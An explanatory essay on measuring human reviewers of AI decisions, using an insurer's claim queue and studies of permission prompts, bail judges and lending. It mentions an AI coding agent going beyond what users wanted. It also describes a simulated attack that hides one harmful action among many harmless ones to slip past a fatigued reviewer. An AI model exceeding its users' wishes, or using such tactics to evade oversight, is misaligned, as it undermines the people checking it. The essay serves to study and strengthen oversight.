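### What happens when the threshold goes up

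Suppose the insurer is worried about errors in its auto-accepted claims and raises the threshold from 0.90 to 0.97. This adds the 20,000 claims scored at 0.95 to the review queue, and 19,000 of them have correct answers. The queue doubles, and the share of wrong answers in it falls from 23% to 14%.

Suppose also that the rarer errors and the heavier workload together reduce the catch rate to 65% and the false override rate to 1%. These figures are invented, and the rarer errors alone would probably reduce both rates by less over this range.

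| | Threshold 0.90 | Threshold 0.97, reviewers unchanged | Threshold 0.97, reviewers less ready to override |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routed claims | 20,000 | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Error rate of routed claims (e) | 23% | 14% | 14% |
| Catch rate (s) | 80% | 80% | 65% |
| False override rate (f) | 3% | 3% | 1% |
| Override rate (O) | 20.7% | 13.8% | 10.0% |
| Errors caught | 3,680 | 4,480 | 3,640 |
| Right answers spoiled | 462 | 1,032 | 344 |
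| Wrong outcomes among all 100,000 claims | 2,982 | 2,752 | 2,904 |

The different mix of claims explains the fall in the override rate from 20.7% to 13.8%, and the change in the reviewers explains the further fall to 10.0%. The reviewers now do twice as many reviews and catch 40 fewer errors. Because they also change fewer right answers to wrong ones, the number of wrong outcomes still falls by 78, but this costs the insurer $80,000.

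Reviewing the new claims avoids $46,000 of losses, but the reviewers now do worse on the claims already in the queue, which costs $38,200. The cost rule leaves out this second effect.

The insurer would also underestimate the AI's errors. If the insurer corrected the log's 10.0% override rate with the old values of s and f, it would estimate that 9.0% of the routed answers were wrong, when the true figure is 14%. A better model can have the same effect without any change to the threshold, because it also makes errors in the queue rarer.

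An insurer that sends more claims to review after every missed error could therefore make its reviewers miss more errors. Lowering the threshold should help them recover, though perhaps not at once. In the skin lesion study, people who had just finished a block with regular feedback and few diseased images were still more conservative in the next block.

### Trust, haste and fatigue

Automation bias adds to the prevalence effect. A reviewer who sees that the AI is usually right has reason to trust it, and may then check less carefully. Blind review prevents this. It also keeps the rarity of the AI's errors from influencing her, since she isn't looking for them. But she can still get tired, and answering from scratch usually takes longer than checking.

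Attention is another part of the explanation. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared searches with targets in 10% of cases to searches with targets in 50%. They attribute most misses of rare targets to people's minds drifting from the task. If the same is true of claims, a reviewer whose mind has drifted could miss an error she would otherwise easily have recognised.

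Two recent surveys of people who supervise AI agents suggest that knowing about the risk doesn't prevent this. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 software developers. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61% often approved at least one kind of agent action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions this way (70%, against 43% of those who knew of none). This difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more actions.

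Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115. Among the 107 who answered questions about permission requests, 33.6% said they had become less careful over time, and 20.6% said they approved requests by default. Interviewees mentioned the number of requests as a reason, and their oversight also varied with time pressure. These figures are self-reported, so the real ones may well be higher. Salerno and colleagues warn against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because they may reflect fatigue. The same caution applies to an insurer that trains its next model on accepted answers.

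### Anthropic's planted command

The clearest measurement of a low catch rate comes from Anthropic's study of permission prompts in Claude Code. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only the text of the prompt had changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

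Only 13.6% of the testers refused the command, while Anthropic's automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. In 800 cases the check blocked a command that the tester approved, and in only 6 the tester refused a command that the check allowed.

Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The drop looks like fatigue or habit, but part of it may arise because people who approve without reading get through prompts faster, so more of them reach 50. Fatigue also can't explain why testers missed about five in six dangerous commands when they had only just started. The prevalence effect, which is people's tendency to miss rare targets, may have contributed, since there was only one dangerous command among dozens of harmless ones.

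The 13.6% may not hold elsewhere, because the testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command deleted files. Anthropic also had an interest in the comparison, since it was promoting its automatic check. The 89% applies only to these commands. Anthropic reported in an earlier article, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, that the check missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. It conceded that the check was arguably a step backwards for people who review every action carefully.

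The 97% approval rate for permission prompts in ordinary use is harder to interpret. Anthropic takes it as a sign that many users click without reading, but acknowledges that most prompts are probably for safe commands, which a perfect reviewer would approve. Users reject 39% of plans, but a plan gives them more to disagree with, and they may reject one simply because they prefer a different approach. Neither percentage is a catch rate, unlike the result for the planted command, where Anthropic knew the right response in advance.

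### Rising approval of AI-written code

Longer records can show whether reviewers change with experience. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten code changes proposed by AI agents on GitHub, a site where programmers share and review code. The data covered 11,429 reviews over about seven months in 2025.

The researchers split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later half. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier halves to 36.8% in the later ones. When they divided each reviewer's history into ten stages, approval rose from 27.9% in the first to 42.4% in the last, while the average number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review. Among individual reviewers, 52% became more approving, 28% became less so, and the rest stayed the same.

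General leniency probably doesn't explain why reviewers approved more of the agents' changes, because they approved fewer of the changes written by people in the same projects. Approval of the agents' changes rose from 30.7% in January to 41.7% in July. Approval of human-written changes fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June and 22.2% in July, though the July figure is based on only 207 reviews. The agents' changes stayed about the same size, so a shift to smaller changes doesn't explain the rise either.

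This still doesn't show that the reviewers became careless. Yu, Jia and colleagues had no measure of code quality, and all four main agents received updates during the period. If the agents' code improved, approving more of it was reasonable. The researchers argue that fewer comments point to less inspection, and they found that the people whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. But better code would produce the same pattern, since reviewers have less to say about a change that needs no correction.

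The study's strongest argument that better agents don't fully explain the rise in approval is that approval followed each reviewer's experience more closely than the calendar date. If they did, the date should have mattered more. But reviewers gain experience as time passes, so the two effects are hard to separate. With experience, reviewers may also learn to give agents clearer instructions and more suitable tasks, which would improve the code they receive. The study shows that approval rose for AI-written code in particular, but not how much of the rise was habit. To find out, researchers would need to know how many defects the reviewers let through.

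### A model of a tiring reviewer

If reviewers get worse as they work, the safest policy may be to send them fewer cases. *Oversight Has a Capacity* illustrates this with a simulation of a person who approves or refuses the actions of a coding agent. The simulated reviewer's reliability r after ℓ reviews is

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)).

The reviewer makes no mistakes in the first C reviews, where C is the reviewer's capacity. Each further review lowers reliability by 2 percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer is 50% reliable after 50 reviews and reaches the minimum after 65.

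The simulation used 125 actions, chosen to include many hard cases. Fixed rules and a language model together gave each action a risk score, and actions that scored above a threshold went to the reviewer. A dangerous action could get through if the software let it pass without review or if the reviewer approved it by mistake. A lower threshold reduces the first kind of failure and increases the second.

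| Capacity C | Safest share of actions to review | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if all are reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every row, reviewing everything is worse than reviewing about two thirds. This result follows largely from the assumed formula, in which the reviewer starts out perfect, never takes a break and gets worse at a fixed rate. Nobody has fitted the formula to real people. One person decided which actions counted as dangerous, and the test of how far reviewers agree on this used a language model playing three personalities. An organisation therefore can't use the table to decide how much to review, but it can look for the same pattern in its own reviewers. If the catch rate falls steeply enough as workload rises, there is a point beyond which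 more review lets more errors through.

In the simulation, an attacker could also exploit a tired reviewer by hiding one harmful action among many harmless ones. When the software sent 88% of routine actions to a reviewer with a capacity of 25, the attack succeeded 40% of the time with 50 harmless actions. When the software sent only 26%, the attack always failed until the attacker used about 100 harmless actions. A fraudster could try something similar by submitting many slightly odd but valid claims before a false one.

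In the model, a higher threshold causes two separate problems for the insurer. Reviewers become more fatigued because each does more reviews, so hiring more reviewers or limiting shift length would reduce fatigue. Errors also become rarer among the reviewed claims because the mix of claims changes, which hiring would not affect.

### Measuring the catch rate with seeded cases

Seeded cases can improve the catch rate as well as measure it, and few other methods improve it. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways of helping people find rare targets, including forcing them to respond more slowly and having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, only inserting short bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, and this also increased false alarms.

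Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, spread the extra targets through the task instead. In one experiment, participants looked for two different letters, each present in 10% of the ordinary searches. The researchers added 50 seeded searches to 150 ordinary ones, and 80% of the seeds contained the same letter. Detection of that letter in the ordinary searches rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. Detection of the other letter rose only from 66.9% to 69.9%, which could have been chance. False alarms stayed below 2%. In another experiment, detection did not improve for a letter that never appeared in the seeds.

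Reviewers therefore learn from the seeds what to look for. If all the insurer's seeds involve a forgotten excess, reviewers will probably get better at checking the excess and no better at noticing altered dates. The measured catch rate would then overstate how often reviewers catch errors the seeds leave out.

#### Building them

A good seed looks like a real mistake by the insurer's own AI. The insurer could build its seeds as follows:

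1. Collect claims that the AI got wrong, as established by adjudication. Some should come from blind review of claims that earlier reviewers had accepted.
2. Change the names, dates and reference numbers so that nobody recognises the claim, and keep the AI's original wrong answer and confidence score.
3. Match the mix of claim types and scores to the real errors in the queue, with enough seeds in the marginal band to measure the catch rate there.
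4. Release the seeds at irregular times through the normal queue, and stop any payment before it leaves the company.
5. Record whether the reviewer overrides the answer, and leave the seeds out of the ordinary override rate.

If the errors in step 1 all come from past overrides, the measured catch rate will tend to be too high, because reviewers have already shown they can catch those errors. In the earlier example, reviewers catch 95% of errors on simple invoices, 50% on complicated ones and 80% overall. Simple invoices make up 79% of the caught errors, so seeds drawn from past overrides would give a catch rate of about 86%.

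The insurer also needs to mix in claims whose answers are known to be right, in the same way, to measure the false override rate. Without that rate, it couldn't tell whether a rise in the catch rate meant that reviewers had become more accurate or were just overriding more answers overall.

#### How many are needed

If the true catch rate is 80%, an estimate from 100 seeds will usually fall within 8 percentage points of it, and an estimate from 400 will usually fall within 4. Detecting a change takes more seeds than estimating a single rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 65%, the insurer would need about 140 seeds before the change and 140 after it. For a fall from 80% to 75%, it would need about 1,100 before and 1,100 after.

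Adding 400 seeds a month would lengthen the queue of 20,000 claims by 2% and cost $1,600 in reviewers' time, not counting the work of building the seeds. It would measure individual reviewers only roughly. If 20 reviewers shared the seeds equally, each would see 20, and a reviewer with a true catch rate of 80% could easily score from 60% to 95%. Anthropic's test planted one command per person, so it measured the group and couldn't identify the careful testers.

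Keeping reviewers alert takes far more seeds. In the first experiment by Becker and colleagues, seeds raised the share of searches with a target from 10% to 25%. In the insurer's queue of 20,000 claims, 400 seeds would raise the share of wrong answers only from 23% to 24.5%, which is unlikely to change reviewers' behaviour. After moving the threshold to 0.97, the insurer would need nearly 4,700 seeds to bring the share back from 14% to 23%, and reviewing them would cost about $18,700 a month. Moving the threshold back would also restore the 23% share, without planting any errors.

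Seeds can also distort the measurement when real errors are very rare. In a queue of 20,000 claims with 200 wrong answers, 400 seeds would triple the number of errors. The measured catch rate would apply to the seeded queue, and reviewers might catch a smaller share of errors if the insurer stopped seeding.

#### Seeds that reviewers recognise

Convincing seeds are difficult to make, as airport security shows. Airports use Threat Image Projection to add fictional threats to X-ray queues, and under EU rules, many require screeners who catch too few of them to retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

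Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, had 51 professional screeners rate 600 X-ray images with these threats added, all from one European airport. After correcting for how they sampled the images, the researchers found that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an unrealistic situation. Some showed a weapon that seemed to pass through another object, and others showed one where no attacker would hide it, such as a gun on top of a small purse. The problem affected 65% of images with loose items in a tray but only 8% of those with a bag or suitcase.

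Screeners at that airport caught 88% of the projected threats. Nobody can tell from this how many real threats they would catch, because they may recognise some of the images as fakes. Riz à Porta and colleagues also warn that screeners might start looking for flaws in the images instead of for weapons.

Recognisable seeds could make the insurer's estimate much too low. Suppose reviewers catch 65% of the errors they don't recognise as seeds, but a third of the seeds are recognisable and they catch all of those. The measured catch rate would be 77%. With the override rate of 10.0% and false override rate of 1% from the earlier example, the insurer would estimate that 11.8% of routed answers were wrong instead of 14%.

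Seeds can be too difficult as well as too easy. If the insurer's staff invented subtle errors that the AI never makes, reviewers would miss more of them than of real ones, and the measured catch rate would be too low. Basing seeds on the AI's own mistakes reduces both risks. The insurer can also show reviewers a mix of old seeds and real errors and ask which are which. If reviewers do better than chance, the insurer should compare the catch rates for the seeds they identified and the seeds they didn't, and replace the recognizable ones.

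## Whether an override is correct

An override shows only that a reviewer and the AI gave different answers. The disagreement is genuine if it remains when a competent reviewer has time to read the whole file and judges the case carefully, without seeing the AI's answer. The override to €380 on the windscreen claim passes this test if a colleague who starts from the invoice and the policy also gets €380.

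Many overrides would fail this test. A reviewer may want to accept €420 but type €240, a slip she would correct on a second look. Another may refuse every claim without a photo of the damage, although the insurer's rules don't require one and her colleagues pay such claims. On some claims, even careful experts disagree. Experienced assessors may differ over whether a storm or years of wear loosened a roof's tiles, with nothing in the file to settle the question.

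A better model wouldn't prevent overrides caused by slips, personal habits, or cases that divide reviewers. Slips need a better input form, habits need training, and divided cases need a rule about who decides. An override that reflects genuine disagreement is evidence against the AI's answer, but it still needs adjudication because careful reviewers can be wrong.

Reviewers' habits are the easiest to find. If the software assigns the 20,000 routed claims at random to 20 reviewers, each gets about 1,000, and each reviewer's override rate will usually differ from the 20.7% average by no more than 2.5 percentage points through chance alone. A reviewer who overrides 30% is probably applying a different standard from her colleagues, though we can't tell from the rate whose standard is better.

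### When reviewers disagree with each other

Suppose two equally good reviewers judge the same claims blind, deciding only whether to pay or refuse, and differ on 12% of them. If each is wrong with probability p and their mistakes are independent, they differ whenever exactly one of them is wrong:

2 × p × (1 − p) = 12%, so p = 6.4%.

If an equally accurate AI replaced one reviewer, the other reviewer would differ from it on 12% of claims, and O would be 12% if the insurer counted each difference as an override. The AI would be right in half of those cases. Even an AI that never made a mistake would have an override rate of 6.4%, these reviewers' false override rate. Reviewers who see the AI's answer first may defer to it on doubtful claims, which would reduce O even if the AI were no more accurate.

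Claims that divide assessors raise O further. If assessors split evenly on 10% of the routed claims, a reviewer drawn at random will override half of the AI's answers to them, whatever those answers are, which adds 5 percentage points to O. These claims have no agreed right answer, so the insurer can't sensibly include them in an error rate or a catch rate and should count them separately.

The plain share of agreement can also flatter reviewers, because two people who pay nearly every claim will agree on most of them by chance. Cohen's kappa, which Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, corrects for this:

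κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Chance agreement is how often the two reviewers would agree if each refused her usual share of claims, chosen at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Kappa depends heavily on the base rate, which here means the share of claims that are invalid. The next table uses the two reviewers from above, who are each wrong on 6.4% of valid claims and 6.4% of invalid ones:

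| Invalid claims | Claims each reviewer refuses | Observed agreement | Chance agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 88% | 50.0% | 0.76 |
| 10% | 15% | 88% | 74.3% | 0.53 |
| 1% | 7% | 88% | 86.5% | 0.11 |

The reviewers are equally good in every row. Kappa falls because most refusals are mistakes when only 1% of claims are invalid, and two reviewers who make mistakes independently rarely refuse the same valid claim.

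When an insurer raises its threshold, wrong answers become rarer in the queue, so the kappa for its reviewers' decisions to accept or override could fall even if they work as well as before. The insurer should report the agreement rate and the base rate next to kappa, and compare kappas only between groups of claims with similar base rates. Kappa also measures consistency, not accuracy, so two reviewers who make the same mistakes can have a kappa of 1.

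### Error rates without known answers

Dawid and Skene published a method in 1979 for estimating each person's error rates when nobody knows the right answers. Several people have to judge the same cases. The calculation then runs in a loop:

1. Guess the right answer to each case, for instance by majority vote.
2. Compare each reviewer's answers with these guesses to estimate how often she makes each kind of mistake.
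3. Recalculate how likely each possible answer is for each case, giving more weight to reviewers with low error rates.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

A small example shows why this can work. Suppose there are two possible answers and reviewers err equally often in both directions. If two reviewers have accuracies a and b and agree on a share A of cases, then

2A − 1 = (2a − 1) × (2b − 1).

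Three reviewers give three such equations for three unknown accuracies. If Anna and Ben agree on 88% of claims, and each of them agrees with Carla on 82%, then Anna and Ben are each wrong 6.4% of the time and Carla 13.3%. Two reviewers wouldn't be enough, because one equation can't determine two accuracies. The method also only works if reviewers are right more often than not, since three people who were usually wrong would agree just as often.

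The equations hold only if reviewers err independently, so that Anna's mistake on a claim doesn't make a mistake by Ben more likely. Difficult claims already make this assumption doubtful, because a faded invoice can mislead everyone. Showing all the reviewers the same AI answer violates it, because a wrong answer biases them all toward the same mistake.

The method can greatly underestimate how often reviewers are wrong. Suppose three of the less careful reviewers from the earlier comparison, who catch 52% of the AI's errors and override 2% of its right answers, decide the same routed claims after seeing the AI's answer. Half of the claims are valid, and mistakes are equally common in both directions. Each reviewer is wrong on 12.6% of the claims, but any two agree on 85.5%, so the method estimates an error rate of only 7.9%.

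If the insurer replaces one of the three reviewers with the AI itself, the method does worse, estimating the AI's error rate at 6.7% when the true rate is 23%. The AI then looks more accurate than the people checking it. If the reviewers accepted everything, the estimated error rate would be zero for both the AI and the reviewers.

In two experiments, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, asked people to judge defendants and varied whether a supposed AI's support came before or after their own judgment. Incorrect support affected their decisions. Dawid and Skene's method therefore suits blind reviews but not the ordinary log.

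### Evidence from real overrides

Overrides seem to improve decisions mainly when people know something the AI doesn't, and even then only some people use the knowledge well.

*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, the child-welfare study, is among the more encouraging. The tool in Allegheny County gave each call a risk score from 1 to 20 and flagged the highest-risk calls for investigation. Workers could override a flag by leaving the call uninvestigated, but they needed a supervisor's approval. After the software fault was discovered, the researchers compared the scores that workers had seen with recalculated ones. Workers had overridden 34% of all flags and 43% of the wrong ones. They evidently had some ability to tell when a flag was wrong, but an override was still only weak evidence that a particular flag was wrong.

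The workers did better with scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the others. The results of the investigations are stronger evidence, because the recalculated score is only another model's estimate. After investigating, the agency accepted for services more than half of the families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the rest. The researchers credit the workers' access to the correct records and their experience of doing the job before the tool existed, but couldn't test either explanation.

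Bail judges did much worse. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) analysed 37,855 cases before 62 judges in a large American city. An algorithm recommended releasing or detaining each defendant. The judges overrode 18% of its recommendations overall, including 12% of those to release and 54% of those to detain.

Nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released, so the researchers couldn't simply compare outcomes. Because the court assigned judges to cases more or less at random, they could estimate, for each judge, how many defendants would have missed a court date or been rearrested if the algorithm had released the same share of people as the judge did. Holding the share constant matters because a judge who prefers to release more people will see more misconduct, even if that judge is no worse at predicting it.

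On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15%. The researchers estimate that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. They also estimate that nearly 70% of judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random.

The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates, and for defendants who looked similar in the data, which is the most important finding for interpreting an override rate. They differed in how they used information the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, substance abuse and finances, and the worse ones to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release.

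The estimates are too imprecise to identify which judges belong to the better group. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, treats the evidence about how that group differs from the other judges as only suggestive, because 62 judges is a small sample. Still, an insurer that ranks its reviewers by override rate could easily be ranking them by something unrelated to skill.

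An override can also change the outcome that researchers use to judge it. *Striking a Balance* (Assamidanov and Powell, 2023) studied 8,352 parolees in Georgia whose risk scores lay near the cutoffs between supervision levels. Officers chose stricter supervision than the algorithm recommended for 1,254 of them and lighter supervision for 941. The stricter overrides reduced rearrests within three years, and the lighter ones had no significant effect. But closer supervision may help almost anyone, so an override could do good even if the score was right. The result therefore doesn't show that the officers judged the risk better than the algorithm. An insurer can check an override more easily, because paying €380 instead of €420 doesn't change what the policy covers.

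### Better overrides without more of them

Studies of lending suggest that which decisions reviewers override matters more than how many. *The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment in which people and an algorithm evaluated loan applications together. The researchers varied how much information the human evaluators had and whether the evaluators could see the algorithm's reasons. The joint decisions were better than those of the people or the algorithm alone.

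In an interview, Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), Lu explains that most of the algorithm's recommendations were right and the gains came from correcting a small number of mistakes. Evaluators did this best when they noticed that the algorithm's stated reasons contradicted each other. Showing them the reasons didn't substantially raise the override rate, but it made the overrides more accurate, so measuring only the override rate would have missed most of the benefit. Disagreeing with the algorithm very frequently made decisions worse.

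*When Should Humans Override AI?*, from the McCombs School of Business, describes an experiment in which an AI judged from short biographies whether people were teachers or professors, and highlighted the words behind each answer. Participants were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI when the highlighted words concerned gender, such as "he" or "she", than when they concerned the job, but their overrides were no more accurate.

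A Chinese company that lends to small businesses provides further evidence that outside information matters. Its AI recommends whether to lend and on what terms, and a loan officer then talks to the applicant for about half an hour and makes the final decision. *The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compares the profit on loans approved in 2024 with an estimate of what the AI's terms would have earned. The officers' changes added profit on average, though results varied widely from loan to loan. The changes added more when officers recorded information that is hard to put in a database, such as whether relatives would support the borrower. They added less at peak hours and around national holidays, which the researchers interpret as a sign of mental fatigue. The comparison covers only approved loans, so it leaves out any good borrowers the officers turned away.

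Reviewers who have extra information may still combine it badly with the AI's answer. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) found that AI predictions didn't improve professional radiologists' performance on average, although information about the context of a case did. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight. They also treated its predictions as independent of what they already knew, which is the double counting in the theoretical model by Amin and colleagues.

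Limiting overrides can make people choose them more carefully. Zhao, Han and colleagues (2026), in *A Simple Solution to Improving Human Supervision of Algorithms*, tested this with 553 workers at a Chinese vending machine company, where an AI decides how much of each product to stock. The researchers randomly gave workers no overrides, unlimited overrides, or at most two reductions per machine. Unlimited overrides cut inventory by 1.95% but also cut sales by 1.19%. Limited overrides cut inventory by 1.28% without hurting sales, because workers picked better products to override.

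A cap on overrides suits vending machines, where each override is a small optional adjustment. In the insurer's queue, 23% of answers are wrong, and a cap would force reviewers to accept answers they knew were wrong. It would also fix the override rate by rule, so O would contain even less information about the model.

### Permission to adjust a forecast

People may want the power to override even if they use it badly. In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) asked 292 participants, mostly university students in Switzerland, to predict how well American pupils had done in a maths test. Each pupil's profile listed nine facts, such as favourite subject and family background. Participants chose to receive a prediction from either a statistical model or another person, and knew that both were equally accurate on average. The researchers had selected human predictions that were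 always within two percentiles of the model's.

One group had to submit the prediction they received, and they chose the model 66% of the time. The other group could change the prediction first, and they chose the model 7 percentage points more often. Their final answers were slightly worse, missing the pupil's true rank by 18.0 percentiles on average, compared with 17.4 for the first group, but they reported more confidence in them.

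Participants adjusted 63% of the predictions, so they weren't accepting them blindly. But they changed only 60% of the predictions that were at least 26 percentiles off, compared with 64% of the better ones, and their changes to the worse predictions were smaller. If the large misses count as errors, those figures are the catch rate and the false override rate, and reviewers like these would override less as the model got worse.

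The loss of accuracy was small, and the task gave participants little chance to do better. They weren't experts, they saw the same facts as the model, and they never learned how accurate their answers were. A claims reviewer, however, can open the policy and find an excess the AI overlooked, so the experiment is a better guide to cases where reviewers see only the data the AI used.

### Why checking the overrides isn't enough

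The insurer can't borrow s and f from any of these studies, so it has to measure its own. An obvious first step is to send every override to an adjudicator. In the running example, the adjudicator would find that 3,680 of the 4,142 overrides corrected an error and 462 spoiled a right answer. This looks like a good result, but the same finding fits very different reviewers:

| Errors missed among the accepted claims | Catch rate (s) | False override rate (f) | Error rate of routed claims (e) |
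|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 2.8% | 18.4% |
| 920 | 80% | 3.0% | 23.0% |
| 5,000 | 42% | 4.1% | 43.4% |

A missed error is by definition a claim that the reviewer accepted, so adjudicating overrides cannot reveal one, however many are adjudicated. The adjudicated overrides do narrow down f, because most accepted answers are likely to be right and the denominator changes little, but they provide almost no information about s.

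The insurer therefore has to adjudicate a random sample of acceptances as well. In the example, 920 of the 15,858 accepted claims (5.8%) are wrong. A sample of 500 would contain about 29 wrong acceptances, from which the insurer could estimate the catch rate at between 75% and 86%. Unlike seeded cases, a random sample can also reveal kinds of mistakes that nobody thought to plant.

### Blind review and adjudication together

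A monthly programme for the insurer could work as follows:

1. Draw 1,000 routed claims at random, hide the AI's answer, and have two reviewers decide each claim separately.
2. From the rest of the queue, draw 400 overrides and 500 acceptances at random.
3. Mix these 900 claims together and give them to adjudicators, who decide each one from the file before seeing what the AI or the reviewer answered.
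4. Have a second adjudicator check every claim where the first one's answer implies a mistake by the reviewer.
5. If the two adjudicators still differ after discussing a claim, record it as divided and leave it out of the error rates.

Mixing the claims matters because an adjudicator who knows she is looking at an override may favor her colleague or the AI from the start.

The blind reviews show which differences are likely to be genuine disagreements. Suppose again that the question is whether to pay or refuse, and that each reviewer working alone is wrong on 6.4% of claims. When one blind reviewer disagrees with the AI, the AI is right about 19% of the time, but when both disagree, it is right only about 1.5% of the time. Adjudicators can therefore focus mostly on the blind-reviewed claims where the two reviewers split. They should still check a few of the others, since a misleading invoice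 could fool both reviewers.

The blind reviews also measure how much the AI's answer influences reviewers. On claims the AI gets wrong, these reviewers would answer correctly about 94% of the time working alone, but they override only 80% of the AI's wrong answers when they see them first. Automation bias could explain the gap. Seeing the AI's answer helps on claims it gets right, where reviewers wrongly override 3% of its answers but would get 6.4% of the claims wrong on their own. Over the whole queue, blind review would leave about 1,280 wrong outcomes and ordinary review 1,382. That small advantage might not justify the extra time blind review takes.

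Where the screen allows it, one reviewer can supply both measurements by recording her own answer before she sees the AI's. Campagner, Fregosi and colleagues, in *Under what influence*, applied this kind of comparison to four medical studies, with 330 clinicians and more than 15,000 decisions. They argue that the first judgment, the AI's advice and the final decision each have to be compared with the right answer to tell whether the advice corrected a mistake or caused one. Knowing how often clinicians agree with the AI or switch to its answer isn't enough.

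#### Estimating the false override rate

To estimate f, the insurer scales the samples up to the whole queue. Of the 400 adjudicated overrides, about 45 will have spoiled a right answer. That is 11%, or roughly 460 of the month's 4,142 overrides. Among the acceptances, about 94% will be right, or 14,900 claims. The estimate is then

f = 460 / (460 + 14,900) = 3.0%.

With samples of this size, the result could easily fall between 2.2% and 3.8%. If the catch rate is 80%, the break-even error rate is then between 7.5% and 9.3%, and the best threshold is between 0.907 and 0.925. The running example has no claims with scores between those two thresholds, but a real insurer might have thousands. Adjudicating more overrides would narrow these ranges.

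As with seeded cases, the insurer can draw extra claims from the marginal band and calculate s and f separately for that band. To calculate s and f for the whole queue, it should weight each claim to account for its chance of selection.

Adjudicators also make mistakes, which do the most harm among the acceptances, where nearly every answer is right. An adjudicator who is wrong on 2% of claims would mark about 300 right answers as wrong in a full month of acceptances. The insurer would then count about 1,200 missed errors instead of 920 and calculate a catch rate of 75% instead of 80%. The second adjudicator in step 4 removes most of these mistakes, provided she too decides the claim before seeing anyone else's answer.

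## What override rates miss about unreviewed cases

Adjudicating the review queue shows the insurer how good its reviewers are, but not how many mistakes the AI makes on the 80,000 claims a month that skip review. Suppose the AI starts misreading a new invoice layout, and its error rate on claims scored at 0.99 rises from 1% to 5%. That adds 2,400 wrong outcomes a month, which cost the insurer $240,000. The override rate stays at 20.7% because the same claims are still routed to reviewers.

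Extrapolating from the routed claims doesn't solve this. Their error rate falls from 35% at a score of 0.65 to 15% at 0.85, and a straight line through those points predicts 5% at 0.95 and 1% at 0.99. Those predictions happen to be right for the running example. But the line would be the same for the overconfident system, which gets 12% of its claims at 0.95 wrong, because that system differs from the running example only above the threshold.

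*Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (Leitão, Saleiro and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from online fraud detection, where analysts might review only the 5% of purchases that are hardest for the model. Their decisions can't be used to infer what they would have decided on the other purchases, because the reviewed purchases differ from the rest. Fraud teams also never learn whether a purchase they declined was fraudulent.

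### Selective labels and verification bias

Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) studied this as the selective labels problem, in which a decision determines whether anyone learns the right answer. For example, when a judge detains a defendant, no one learns whether the defendant would have returned to court if released. For the insurer, the decision is whether to send a case to a reviewer.

*Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) sets out the two assumptions on which standard corrections rest. Ignorability means that among cases with the same recorded information, those with known answers are typical of the rest. Positivity means that every case had some chance of getting a known answer. If both hold, an analyst can use inverse probability weighting, which weights each case with a known answer by 1 divided by its chance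 of getting one. A case with a one-in-ten chance therefore counts as ten.

In court, ignorability is doubtful because judges react to things that nobody records, such as a defendant's manner. Ignorability is not a problem in confidence routing, because the software routes claims on the score alone and the score is recorded. But positivity fails because a claim scored at 0.95 has no chance of review, which leaves no reviewed claims at that score to weight.

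De-Arteaga and her co-authors propose filling in some of the missing outcomes with the experts' own judgments. Where experts almost always make the same decision, the analyst assumes that they are right and adds those cases to the data. The researchers tried this on 83,311 referrals to the Allegheny County child-welfare hotline and found little difference in overall performance. They then altered the data so that workers confidently and correctly screened out many calls. A model trained only on known outcomes did badly when the test included those calls, but a test on known outcomes alone didn't reveal the problem. The insurer can't use this method because no expert looks at its high-confidence claims, and it can't assume that the AI's confident answers are right when that is what it wants to find out.

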